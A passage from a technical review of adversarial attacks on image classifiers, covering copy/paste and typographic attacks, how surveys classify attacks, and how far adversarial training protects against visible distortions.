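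The average over all neurons rose from 0.059 to 0.099. This is still low, partly because of the threshold. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, even a neuron that is active only on that concept can't score more than 0.5 / 5 = 0.1.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. An attacker can exploit such neurons. For example, one that contributed to the label "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the network's label from "corridor" to "clean room". This worked quite reliably at different sizes and positions unless the igloo was very small. Pasting a cradle into a photograph of a street to produce the label "fire escape" was less reliable.

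The igloo did not have the same effect on other networks trained on the same scenes, so the mistake was probably specific to this network. In another test, the researchers recoloured the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue. Several networks then changed their label to "grotto", which suggests a bias in their shared training data.

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the formulas with ordinary phrases. Their method, MILAN, collects regions from the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly and searches for the description $d$ with the highest value of

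$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

Here $E$ is the set of regions, $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe them as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use this description for an arbitrary neuron. Two models estimate these probabilities, trained on 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for about 20,000 neurons. *CoSy* (2024) points out that needing a specially collected dataset limits the method's use on other tasks.

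The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.0005. With the researchers' setting of $\lambda = 0.2$, the scores are -1.70 and -1.01, so the more specific phrase scores higher even though people would choose it slightly less often for these regions.

MILAN's descriptions of neurons from an ImageNet ResNet that it had not trained on scored 0.35 for similarity to human descriptions, compared with 0.27 for ordinary captioning and 0.01 for Mu and Andreas's formulas. The score measures agreement with people who saw the same regions, so a high value doesn't guarantee that a description predicts what the network will do. MILAN can also miss the unexpected second meanings that attackers hope to find. For example, it left out the cupcakes when describing a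 neuron that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes.

Hernandez and colleagues used the descriptions, together with the weights connecting neurons to classes, to design three copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks, each for a single source picture. Neither method of describing neurons lets an attacker choose both the source and the target class in advance. The attacker has to search for an unusual neuron and use whatever misclassification it makes possible.

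### The bee and the traffic light

Casper and colleagues could choose both classes because they started from adversarial patches they had made with an image generator. They chose "bee" as the source and "fly" as the target, and optimised patches to make a ResNet-50 label bees as flies. The patches contained brightly coloured balls, which suggested that the network treats a bee with coloured balls as a fly. A traffic light is a natural object with coloured circles, so it might have the same effect.

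In one experiment, pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee changed the network's answer from "bee", with 55% confidence, to "fly", with 97% confidence. The probability of "fly" was therefore at most 45% before the change, and that of "bee" was at most 3% afterwards, so the odds of "fly" against "bee" rose at least about 40-fold.

The researchers also selected this example. They allowed themselves up to ten natural patches for the attack. They tested 50 bee pictures but showed only the six in which confidence in "fly" rose most, and the average confidences they reported cover only those six. The display could look the same whether the traffic light worked on all 50 pictures or only on those six, so the example shows that the mistake is possible but not how common it is.

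The network does not classify a traffic light by itself as a fly, so the result also depends on the bee. The table gives made-up logits that would produce this pattern.

| Picture | "Bee" | "Fly" | "Traffic light" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | 5 | 0 | Bee |
| Street with a traffic light | 0 | 2 | 8 | Traffic light |
| Bee with a small traffic light pasted in | 5 | 7 | 4 | Fly |

Bees and flies share many features, so "fly" is already a close second in the bee picture. The traffic light raises the "fly" score by only 2, but that is enough to put it first. In the street picture, "fly" is still far below the top score after the same 2-point increase.

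The effects on "fly" in this table add up (5 + 2 = 7), so a surprising label doesn't require an interaction between patches. Testing whether the real network had one would require comparing the logit for "fly" in four versions of the picture: with only the bee, with only the traffic light, with both and with neither.

Casper and colleagues found some evidence that the source class matters. Patches that made the network label traffic lights as flies looked different from those that made it label bees as flies. Using a method inspired by the activation atlas, the researchers also generated pictures that strongly activated "fly" without starting from a source picture, and saw little in them that resembled a traffic light. In another attack, adding a blue object made the network label an Indian elephant as an African one, although the generated pictures of African elephants were no bluer than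 those of Indian elephants. The researchers made these comparisons by eye, from a few pictures per class.

### Searching without a person

A person had to interpret the features and choose the objects in all of these attacks. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search with a method called SNAFUE, which they used on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet:

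1. Use an image generator to make 30 adversarial patches for a chosen source and target class, and keep the ten most effective.
2. Run these patches and roughly 250,000 natural pictures through the network, and record the activations just before the logits.
3. Find the 300 natural pictures whose activations are most similar to those of the adversarial patches, leaving out any picture for which the target is among the network's top ten classes.
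4. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 pictures of the source class, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target most.

The comparison in step 3 gives more weight to the most effective adversarial patches and to activations that are similar across all of them. The pasted pictures are fairly large, covering about 15% of the image.

The researchers knew of nine earlier copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks, three each from Carter and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues, and the study with the bee. SNAFUE found successful patches for all nine. The researchers then ran two larger searches. The first paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with. The second paired ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related classes, because a car's vision system could cause an accident if it mistook a pedestrian for something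 else.

| Result | Easily confused classes | Clothing to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Class pairs | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches selected | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches that worked on at least half the source pictures | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs in which some patch fooled the network at least once | 4,999 | 87 |

The last row is a weak test because ten patches and 50 source pictures gave each pair 500 chances to produce one success. The first search also used two classes that the network already had trouble distinguishing.

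For comparison, the researchers cut patches from the centres of pictures of the target class and screened them just as strictly. Of these, 10.4% worked on at least half the source pictures, compared with 6.9% for SNAFUE. The lower rate counts less against SNAFUE because the method tries to exclude pictures that look like the target. A more useful baseline would be 300 randomly chosen natural pictures, screened down to ten. Without it, we can't tell how much of SNAFUE's success came from matching activations and how much from trying 300 pictures and keeping the best.

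The success rates may also be somewhat inflated. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, and SNAFUE used all 50 to choose the patches. If the researchers measured success on the same pictures, as their description suggests, the patches would probably do worse on new pictures.

Many of the mistakes were easy to describe. Cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles. The researchers attribute both to biases in the training data. They attribute other mistakes to the network's own features. For example, black-and-white birds produced the label "killer whale", and red or orange cars produced "fiddler crab".

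Other attacks were less informative. To make the classifier mistake hippopotamuses for Indian elephants, SNAFUE selected pictures of African elephants, which the filter had failed to remove. In an attack meant to make it mistake one reddish dog breed for another, the patches shared brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, so a person couldn't tell which of these mattered. Automatic captions identified the cats and the children but described the red cars only as "vehicles, mainly cars", omitting the colour that seemed to matter.

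In the clothing attacks, synthetic patches usually worked on more than half the source pictures, while natural ones almost never did. Patches could therefore make the network classify clothing as traffic, but either few natural objects have the right features or SNAFUE failed to find them. Making more synthetic patches per attack didn't help, probably because they were too similar, so the search may have missed other kinds of weaknesses.

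### Flaws planted on purpose

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a mistake in an ordinary network. Casper and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark by implanting the faults themselves, so they know which trigger causes each mistake.

In the SNAFUE paper, the researchers compared SNAFUE, the automated search, with eight other interpretability tools, which are methods for finding out what a network has learned. SNAFUE and the generator-made patches helped people most, and combinations of tools helped more than any single tool. The two methods can complement each other because the generator can draw a feature that no available photograph contains, while a natural photograph is easier to recognise.

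The test may have favoured SNAFUE, though, because its collection of natural pictures included four of the planted triggers. SNAFUE can't find a feature that is missing from its collection, and someone looking for an unknown flaw can't be sure that the collection includes the feature that triggers it.

### Words as adversarial objects

An attacker can also put a written word in the picture. This works especially well on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP turns the picture and each class name into lists of numbers, then picks the class whose list has the highest dot product with the picture's list. Because CLIP is trained to connect pictures with words, a word in the picture can act as evidence for the class it names.

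*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes neurons in a convolutional version of CLIP that respond to the same idea in a photograph, a drawing or writing. In the paper's best-known attack, Gabriel Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The attack can target any class that CLIP connects with a written word, and the attacker needs neither gradients nor a search through photographs.

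Other classifiers can learn to rely on writing if the text in their training pictures correlates with the labels. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions to find the neurons in such a classifier that responded to text. Deleting those neurons made the classifier more accurate on test pictures with misleading text.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, traced the effect of text in a picture through the vision transformer of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between the network's parts that can reproduce a behaviour. They ran the same picture through the network with and without an added word. Then, in the run with the word, they replaced the signal in one connection at a time with the signal from the run without it. If this barely affected the score for the attacked class, they dropped the connection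 from the circuit.

The next step was to weaken the attack while the network was running. For each part of the circuit, they averaged the difference between its activations with and without text, which gave a direction $v$. They then removed some of the activation $h$ along that direction:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha \max\!\left(0, \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\right) v$$

If $h = (3, 1)$, $v = (1, 0)$ and the strength $\alpha$ is 1, the result is (0, 1), which removes the text component and leaves the rest unchanged. If $h$ points away from $v$, the maximum is zero and $h$ stays the same.

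The table shows averages over different attack words, before and after this change.

| Position of the text | Attack success | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large text on the picture | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% |
| Small text on the picture | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% |
| Text in a bezel-style overlay | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% |

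The researchers picked settings that reduced attack success by about 90%, so the accuracy columns are more informative than the first column. Accuracy on clean pictures fell slightly for text on the picture itself but by about seven percentage points for the bezel. Accuracy on attacked pictures remained lower than on clean ones, so stopping the network from choosing the written word did not always restore the correct label. The researchers extracted the circuits for 13 words that already worked well as attacks, and attacks using other words might succeed more often.

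Changing random circuits of the same size didn't produce the same pattern, so the chosen connections seem to be responsible for the text's effect, though they may not be the only ones. When the researchers repeated the search for circuits that recognise ordinary classes, using different pictures of the same class, the resulting circuits had an overlap (IoU) of only 0.6 to 0.8. Żukowska and colleagues take this to mean that a network has several partly overlapping ways of doing the same thing.

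### When does an attack support an explanation?

A copy/paste attack is good evidence for an explanation only if it would probably have failed had the explanation been wrong. Trying several objects weakens the evidence. Suppose any photograph has a 10% chance of changing the label for reasons unrelated to the explanation. If the researcher tries ten independent photographs, the chance that at least one works is 1 - 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. It would help to report the failures and to try an equal number of objects that should *not* work if the explanation is right.

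Several explanations can also predict the same result. The traffic light might have worked because of its coloured circles, its dark casing or the part of the bee it covered. A noise patch like the one Carter and colleagues used would test only the last explanation. To test the others, a researcher could paste in a traffic light with grey lamps, or coloured balls without a casing. If the grey lamps worked just as well, the explanation based on coloured circles would be wrong, even though the attack it inspired had succeeded.

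Explanations based on a single neuron need a further test. The igloo may activate the "clean room" neuron without that neuron causing the label to change, since the igloo also affects many other neurons. A researcher could paste in the igloo while holding the "clean room" neuron at its original value. If the label still changed, the neuron would not be necessary for the attack. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their explanations as causal proof. The work on circuits in OpenCLIP comes closer to such proof because it directly changes the signals inside the network.

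A failed attack is also hard to interpret. The explanation may be wrong, or the chosen photograph may activate the feature too weakly or bring in other features that cancel its effect. A researcher could check by measuring the feature's activation in the combined picture. The failure is evidence against the explanation if the target's logit did not rise even though the feature was strongly active, but it doesn't test the explanation if the feature was barely active.

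## How do surveys classify these attacks?

Most surveys sort attacks by what the attacker knows, wants and may change, but they disagree about the categories. *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision* (Xu, Lu and Wang, 2025) compared six earlier surveys and found no common standard for classifying attacks.

Akhtar and Mian's 2018 survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, is now mainly useful as history. It predates the baseball attack on a grey whale image, the feature attack FIA, patches generated by BigGAN and all attacks that use diffusion models. Its sequel, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), has a section on why adversarial examples exist.

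*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest current classification. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes it to give the field a shared vocabulary. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks on computer vision, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) covers defences.

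Many other recent surveys are specialised. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) covers attacks that change a single pixel, and *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) covers attacks on systems that check whether two photographs show the same person. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) is broader, but it is about language models that also accept pictures, sound or video.

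| Survey | Year and scope | Selection and size | Axes | Place of internal or visible features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | 2025, all machine learning | Literature review, talks with experts and own research | Type of system, stage, goal, capabilities, knowledge | No class for internal layers; visible stickers under "physically realizable" |
| Guo and colleagues | 2025, attacks on computer vision | No search method in the introduction | Knowledge, mechanism, objective, domain | Internal layers under "latent-space"; patches under "physically realizable" |
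| Xu and colleagues | 2025, attacks and defences in computer vision | Classic and representative papers, others left out on purpose | Target, knowledge, structure of the change, bound | No class for internal layers; "patch-based" and "semantic" attacks |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 2025, defences for classifiers and object detectors | Recent defences, 152 references | Type of defence; form and application of physical attacks | Copy/paste listed as a physical "patch" |
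| Wang, Ge and colleagues | 2026, transfer between image classifiers | More than 100 attacks | Targeted or not, then six types of method | Internal layers mostly under "advanced objective function" |
| *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* | 2021, includes explanations | 456 references | Explanations grouped by whether a perturbation suits one image or many | Neither has its own group among the explanations |
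| *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* | 2026, multimodal language models | 88 works | Attacker's main goal, then technique | "Representation-level exploits" are one technique |
| *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* | 2026, attacks with diffusion models | 50 papers, 18 on image classifiers | Type of target, then the diffusion model's role | "Latent perturbation" and "patch/physical" are two of the roles |

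Even the longest of these reference lists is a small sample. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning posted between 2021 and July 2024. A type of attack's absence from a survey is therefore weak evidence that nobody has studied it, especially if the survey doesn't explain how its papers were chosen. Surveys can also omit entire tasks. Of the ten earlier surveys that Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared, only one covered object detection.

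Research papers may also be a poor sample of what attackers do. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation.

### What the usual axes record

Surveys most often classify these attacks by the attacker's knowledge, but they define "white-box" differently. Guo and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the network's architecture and weights. Vassilev and colleagues add the training data and training settings. Between white-box and black-box, many surveys have a "grey-box" category for partial knowledge, though Xu and colleagues found hardly any attacks designed for it.

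Transfer attacks are harder to classify. FIA needs the source network's weights but not the target's, so it is white-box for the source and black-box for the target. Xu and colleagues and Wang, Ge and colleagues both treat transfer as a kind of black-box attack, while Vassilev and colleagues discuss it under a separate heading. Kilany and Mahfouz use "semi-white box" for attacks that need the target network to train an image generator but not to run the generator afterwards.

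Surveys define "goal" even less consistently. Guo and colleagues and Xu and colleagues use it for whether an attack is targeted or untargeted. Vassilev and colleagues classify goals by whether the attacker violates the system's availability, its integrity or the privacy of its data. By that standard, every attack on a classifier described so far has the same goal, violating integrity, because each makes the classifier give wrong answers. Kilany and Mahfouz also distinguish between avoiding recognition and impersonating someone else.

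Xu and colleagues distinguish attacks that limit the change to an image by a norm, attacks that limit it by a measure of perceptual similarity, and attacks that set no explicit limit. The norms include l2, l-infinity and l0. The l0 norm counts how many pixels change, so a one-pixel attack has an l0 budget of 1.

Finally, surveys commonly separate digital attacks from physical ones, which must still work after being printed, lit and photographed. This distinction describes how the attacker delivers the image, so one attack can be both. Casper and colleagues, for example, tested the same generated patches digitally and as printouts.

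Definitions of an adversarial example also differ. The NIST glossary defines it as a modified test sample that makes a model misclassify or misbehave, with no limit on the change. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also require that a person give the same label as before and that the two images stay close in the features that person uses. An image of a corridor with a large igloo pasted into it meets the NIST definition but might fail the second. A picture that a diffusion model generates from scratch fits neither definition well, because there is no original sample to modify.

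### Four attacks in two schemes

The next table classifies four attacks under the schemes of Guo and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues. Both surveys classify PGD directly. The other placements are based on the surveys' definitions and on similar attacks they discuss.

| Attack | Domain, after Guo and colleagues | Structure and bound, after Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Pixel space | Noise, limited by a norm |
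| FIA, which changes pixels to suppress features in a middle layer | Latent space | Noise, limited by a norm |
| A patch drawn by BigGAN | Physical, but also fits latent space | Patch, but also fits semantic; bound unclear |
| A traffic light pasted into a picture of a bee | No clear place | Patch; bound unclear |

The schemes differ most clearly on FIA. Xu and colleagues' criteria group it with PGD because both make faint changes within a norm limit, but Guo and colleagues' criteria separate the two because FIA targets the network's internal features.

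That separation reflects a real difference, but the latent-space class mixes two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker changes pixels to alter the classifier's activations. In the other, the attacker changes the internal code of an image generator, which then draws a new picture. Guo and colleagues describe the whole class as targeting internal features rather than directly modifying the input, but this fits only the second kind. FIA, for example, belongs to the first kind and can reach a classifier's middle layer only by changing the input.

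The generated patch fits two of Guo and colleagues' domains. The attacker optimises a generator's activations, which suggests the latent space domain, but the resulting patch can be printed, which suggests the physical domain. Guo and colleagues discuss similar patches, made with BigGAN and StyleGAN to fool object detectors, under physical attacks.

Whether a patch attack counts as bounded depends on how one describes it. Xu and colleagues give images made by generative adversarial networks as an example of unrestricted attacks. But a patch that covers 1/16 of a 224 × 224 image changes at most 3,136 of its 50,176 pixels, so it meets an l0 limit, which caps the number of changed pixels.

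The traffic light attack is hard to classify under Guo and colleagues' scheme. Pasting in the traffic light changes pixels, but their pixel-space attacks are mostly faint, calculated perturbations. The attack doesn't manipulate a latent code, and it's physical only if someone puts a real traffic light in front of the camera. Chattopadhyay and colleagues nevertheless list "Copy/Paste Attack" in a table of physical attacks.

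In the NIST taxonomy, all four are "evasion" attacks, which alter the input to a trained model. Vassilev and colleagues name PGD and discuss physical attacks separately. Their closest match to the traffic light is a sentence about objects that look innocuous to people but cause a misclassification.

### What the axes leave out

None of these axes classifies attacks by the learned structure they use. Carter and colleagues' baseball and noodle attacks would share a category in every scheme above, because both are targeted and use a pasted photograph, and the researchers designed both with access to the network's activations.

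However, the baseball mistake appears to come from a shared detector, and the noodle mistake from a real correlation in the training pictures. Adding photographs of noodles in frying pans might correct the noodle mistake, but there's no reason to expect an equally simple fix for the baseball one.

Wang, Ge and colleagues sort attacks by which part of the calculation they change, such as the gradient, the input or the loss. This is closer to how the attacks work, but it puts attacks that use internal features in different categories. FIA is under "advanced objective function", an attack that adds noise to feature maps is under "model-related", and one that trains a generator to disrupt features is under "generation-based". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses: An Interpretation Perspective* (2020) is unusual in approaching the subject through methods for explaining what a network has learned.

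The gap exists partly because papers normally state an attack's budget, goal and required access, while the learned structure it exploits is a hypothesis that takes further experiments to test. The traffic-light attack, for example, still has several possible explanations. A survey could add an axis for the proposed structure, but it would also have to record how well anyone had tested the proposal.

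### Do the cited papers support the surveys?

According to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, there is arguably still no consensus on why adversarial examples exist, as many explanations fail to generalise and others conflict. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes model linearity as one of the most widely accepted explanations, but also mentions experiments in which linear classifiers were not always vulnerable. In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) present the causes as hypotheses.

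Vassilev and colleagues mention only the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues, which they call a possible explanation for adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues were less cautious in their abstract, writing that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed" to such features. The caution seems right, since Ilyas and colleagues later accepted that some adversarial examples have other causes. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) also describes later work suggesting that non-robust features may be shortcuts useful only under a particular way of training.

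The original study by Wang, Ren and colleagues linked better transfer to lower, but not necessarily negative, interactions within a perturbation. One of the attacks that transferred better than PGD still had a positive average interaction. Wang, Ge and colleagues change this finding in their short summary, writing that *negative* interactions improve transfer.

More seriously, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report a result that later work has overturned. They say that defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities, cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. In their entry on the method, they do not mention the Carlini-Wagner attack, which Vassilev and colleagues say was effective against defensive distillation.

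The entry attributes the improvement to gradients that were smaller by a factor of 10³⁰. This is a warning sign because tiny gradients can stop an attack that relies on them without moving the decision boundary any further from the image.

### Why surveys can't rank attacks

A good survey can show which kinds of attack exist, what people call them and where little has been published. It can't rank attacks by copying success rates from the original papers. Guo and colleagues, for example, quote 99% for an attack that reflects light onto objects and 87% for one that projects light onto traffic signs. The 12-point gap doesn't show that reflected light is the stronger method, because the figures come from different experiments.

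Wang, Ge and colleagues avoided much of this problem by rerunning attacks under the same conditions. They found that some newer methods had looked good partly because their inventors compared them with weak alternatives. For example, the basic iterative gradient-sign attack had an average success rate of 27.7%, and a variant that also uses the size of the gradient reached 31.4%, but the older momentum attack reached 38.3%. These averages cover 13 networks and defences, including the source network.

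A shared test's ranking of attacks applies only to the threat model it tests. BFA, which attacks internal features, had the highest average among the untargeted attacks that change the loss, at 71.6%. When Wang, Ge and colleagues gave it a target class, its average fell to 4.3%, while CFM, which was designed for targeted attacks and mixes in features from clean images, reached 37.7%.

The targeted results also support the view that ordinary mistakes make up most of the 40% error that even weak untargeted attacks seemed to cause in the adversarially trained network. With a chosen target class, all but one of the listed attacks succeeded against this network at most 0.3% of the time. Targeted attacks are generally harder, but ordinary mistakes would also rarely match the chosen class. The exception, OPS, succeeded 45.2% of the time. This is higher than its rate against any undefended network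 other than the source, so the figure may be an error in the table.

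## Does training against small perturbations protect against visible features?

Adversarial training makes a network much harder to fool with small perturbations. It gives weaker protection against other kinds of distortion, and almost none against some large, visible changes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues similarly conclude that each defence tends to resist particular attacks and that none resists them all.

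### How adversarial training works

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as a minimum over the network's weights $w$ of a maximum over the allowed perturbations:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} J_w(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the defender's problem, which is to find weights that keep even this worst loss low. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training uses an approximate attack, usually PGD. One round works as follows:

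1. Take a batch of training images and their correct labels.
2. Run several PGD steps on each image, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, still with the correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, then move on to the next batch.

Training has to compute new perturbations in every round because those that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. Each PGD step also needs its own backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) therefore estimates the total training time as the ordinary time multiplied by the number of attack steps. With ten steps, training takes roughly ten times as long.

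A weak attack in step 2 gives weak protection. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained ImageNet networks on single-step attacks and found that they became robust to single-step attacks. Some of these networks classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. This can happen because the attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so a network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation.

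### Results within the trained budget

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues rank defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. The table shows l-infinity results from the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 and the project's ImageNet list.

| Data and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
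|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best on the leaderboard (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best convolutional network (ConvNeXt-L) | 78.02% | 58.48% |
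| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best on the list (Swin-L, a vision transformer) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reports a higher accuracy on ImageNet, 71.0% under AutoAttack with an l-infinity limit, for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images.

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12.5 percentage points between the two ResNet-50s in the table. The best CIFAR-10 network seems to lose only about one point, but that comparison is less fair because the network is much larger than the ordinary one and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images.

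### Other kinds of distortion

Some of the protection from l-infinity training carries over to other norms. Wang's network improved on the previous best results for l-infinity-trained networks by about 14 points under l2 attacks and 13 under l1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. Singh, Croce and Hein found that replacing a network's first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutions also improved robustness to both unseen norms.

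Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested changes that look quite different from small perturbations. They built 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and chose eight as the core of an ImageNet benchmark. Each attack is a function $A$ that alters the image according to a list of settings $\delta$, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = A(x, \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

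PGD adjusts the settings to fool the network. The budget limits the settings rather than the pixels, so the change to the picture can be large and easy to see.

The next table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50s under these attacks, with ordinary small perturbations in the first row for comparison. The last column shows how often people chose the right label.

| Attack | Change to the image | Ordinary training | Trained at l-infinity 8/255 | Trained at l2 length 5 | People |
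|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity 4/255 | Small changes to pixels | 0.0% | 38.9% | 34.1% | – |
| JPEG | Changes to the compressed image | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 93.4% |
| Wood | Rings like wood grain | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% | 91.4% |
| Snow | Snowflakes | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 90.0% |
| Glitch | Colours shifted in horizontal bars | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 80.2% |
| Elastic | Smooth warping | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 92.0% |
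| Pixel | Blocks of averaged colour | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 92.6% |
| Gabor | Overlaid noise pattern | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 93.4% |
| Kaleidoscope | Overlaid coloured polygons | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 93.0% |

Averaged over the eight core attacks, accuracy was 1.6% after ordinary training, 10.0% after l-infinity training and 13.9% after l2 training. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore recommend l2 training as the stronger baseline, but its whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Without it, the averages are 10.4% for l-infinity and 10.2% for l2. JPEG's frequency transform roughly preserves the length of a change, so this attack may be the one most like an l2 perturbation.

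People had an easier task than the networks, because they answered multiple-choice questions about 200 classes while the networks chose among 1,000. Still, they correctly identified 95.4% of clean images and about 91% of attacked ones, so most of the attacks left the object recognisable. Glitch was the main exception, as people marked 16% of its images as corrupted or ambiguous.

Larger networks did better. An ordinary ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters averaged 9.7% accuracy on the eight core attacks, while an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base of the same size averaged 22.3%. DINOv2, a large vision transformer with no adversarial training, had the highest average, 27.7%. That figure may be too high, because the eight attacks rely on PGD, which evidently failed to find perturbations that worked against DINOv2. The model kept 15.3% accuracy under ordinary PGD at 4/255, but AutoAttack reduced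 this to 0.0%.

### Training harder against one norm

A larger training budget does not always give broader protection. In an earlier version of the same work, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes with l-infinity budgets of up to 32 brightness steps. They scored each network by comparing its accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy they could get by training on that attack directly, where 100 means the two are equal.

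| Training budget (steps out of 255) | Clean accuracy | Score on l-infinity attacks | Average score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a budget of 4, the network became more robust both to the l-infinity attack it was trained on and to the other attacks. Beyond 8, it kept improving against l-infinity attacks for a while but became less robust to the others. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of that loss, since clean accuracy fell by 11% between budgets of 8 and 32 while the average score fell by 25%. Kaufmann and colleagues used l-infinity budgets of only 2 to 8 steps for their ResNet-50s, so they saw the improvement but not the decline.

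### Polygons, patches and fog

Of the core attacks, Kaleidoscope is the most like pasting an object into a picture, and adversarial training barely helped against it. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base scored only 2.5%, while an ordinary ConvNeXt-V2-large with no resistance to small perturbations scored 16.1%.

The attacker hardly needs to optimise the polygons. With random polygons, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified only 6.3% of images correctly. An adversarially trained Swin-small, a vision transformer, classified 10.2% correctly, compared with 60.7% for an ordinary ConvNeXt-V2-tiny. These networks differ in more than their training, so the gap can't be attributed to adversarial training alone. But the Swin-small result does show that a network can resist designed perturbations and still fail when random visible polygons are added.

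Adversarial patches are also far outside the usual training budgets. A patch that covers 1/16 of a 224 × 224 image replaces 9,408 pixel values. If it changes each value by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the l2 length of the whole change is about 29, nearly six times the l2 budget in the table of attacks. The change to each value is almost ten times an l-infinity budget of 8/255. A network might still resist some patches, as it resists some snow, but its training does not ensure that it will.

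There is little direct evidence on generator-made patches. When Casper and colleagues made patches to transfer between networks, they included two adversarially trained ResNet-50s in the group they optimised against. But they reported results only for an ordinary ResNet-50 outside the group, so the experiment does not show how well those two networks resisted the patches.

Adversarially trained networks can also do poorly on foggy images. Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across the full set of CIFAR-10 corruptions, so fog is an unfavourable case.

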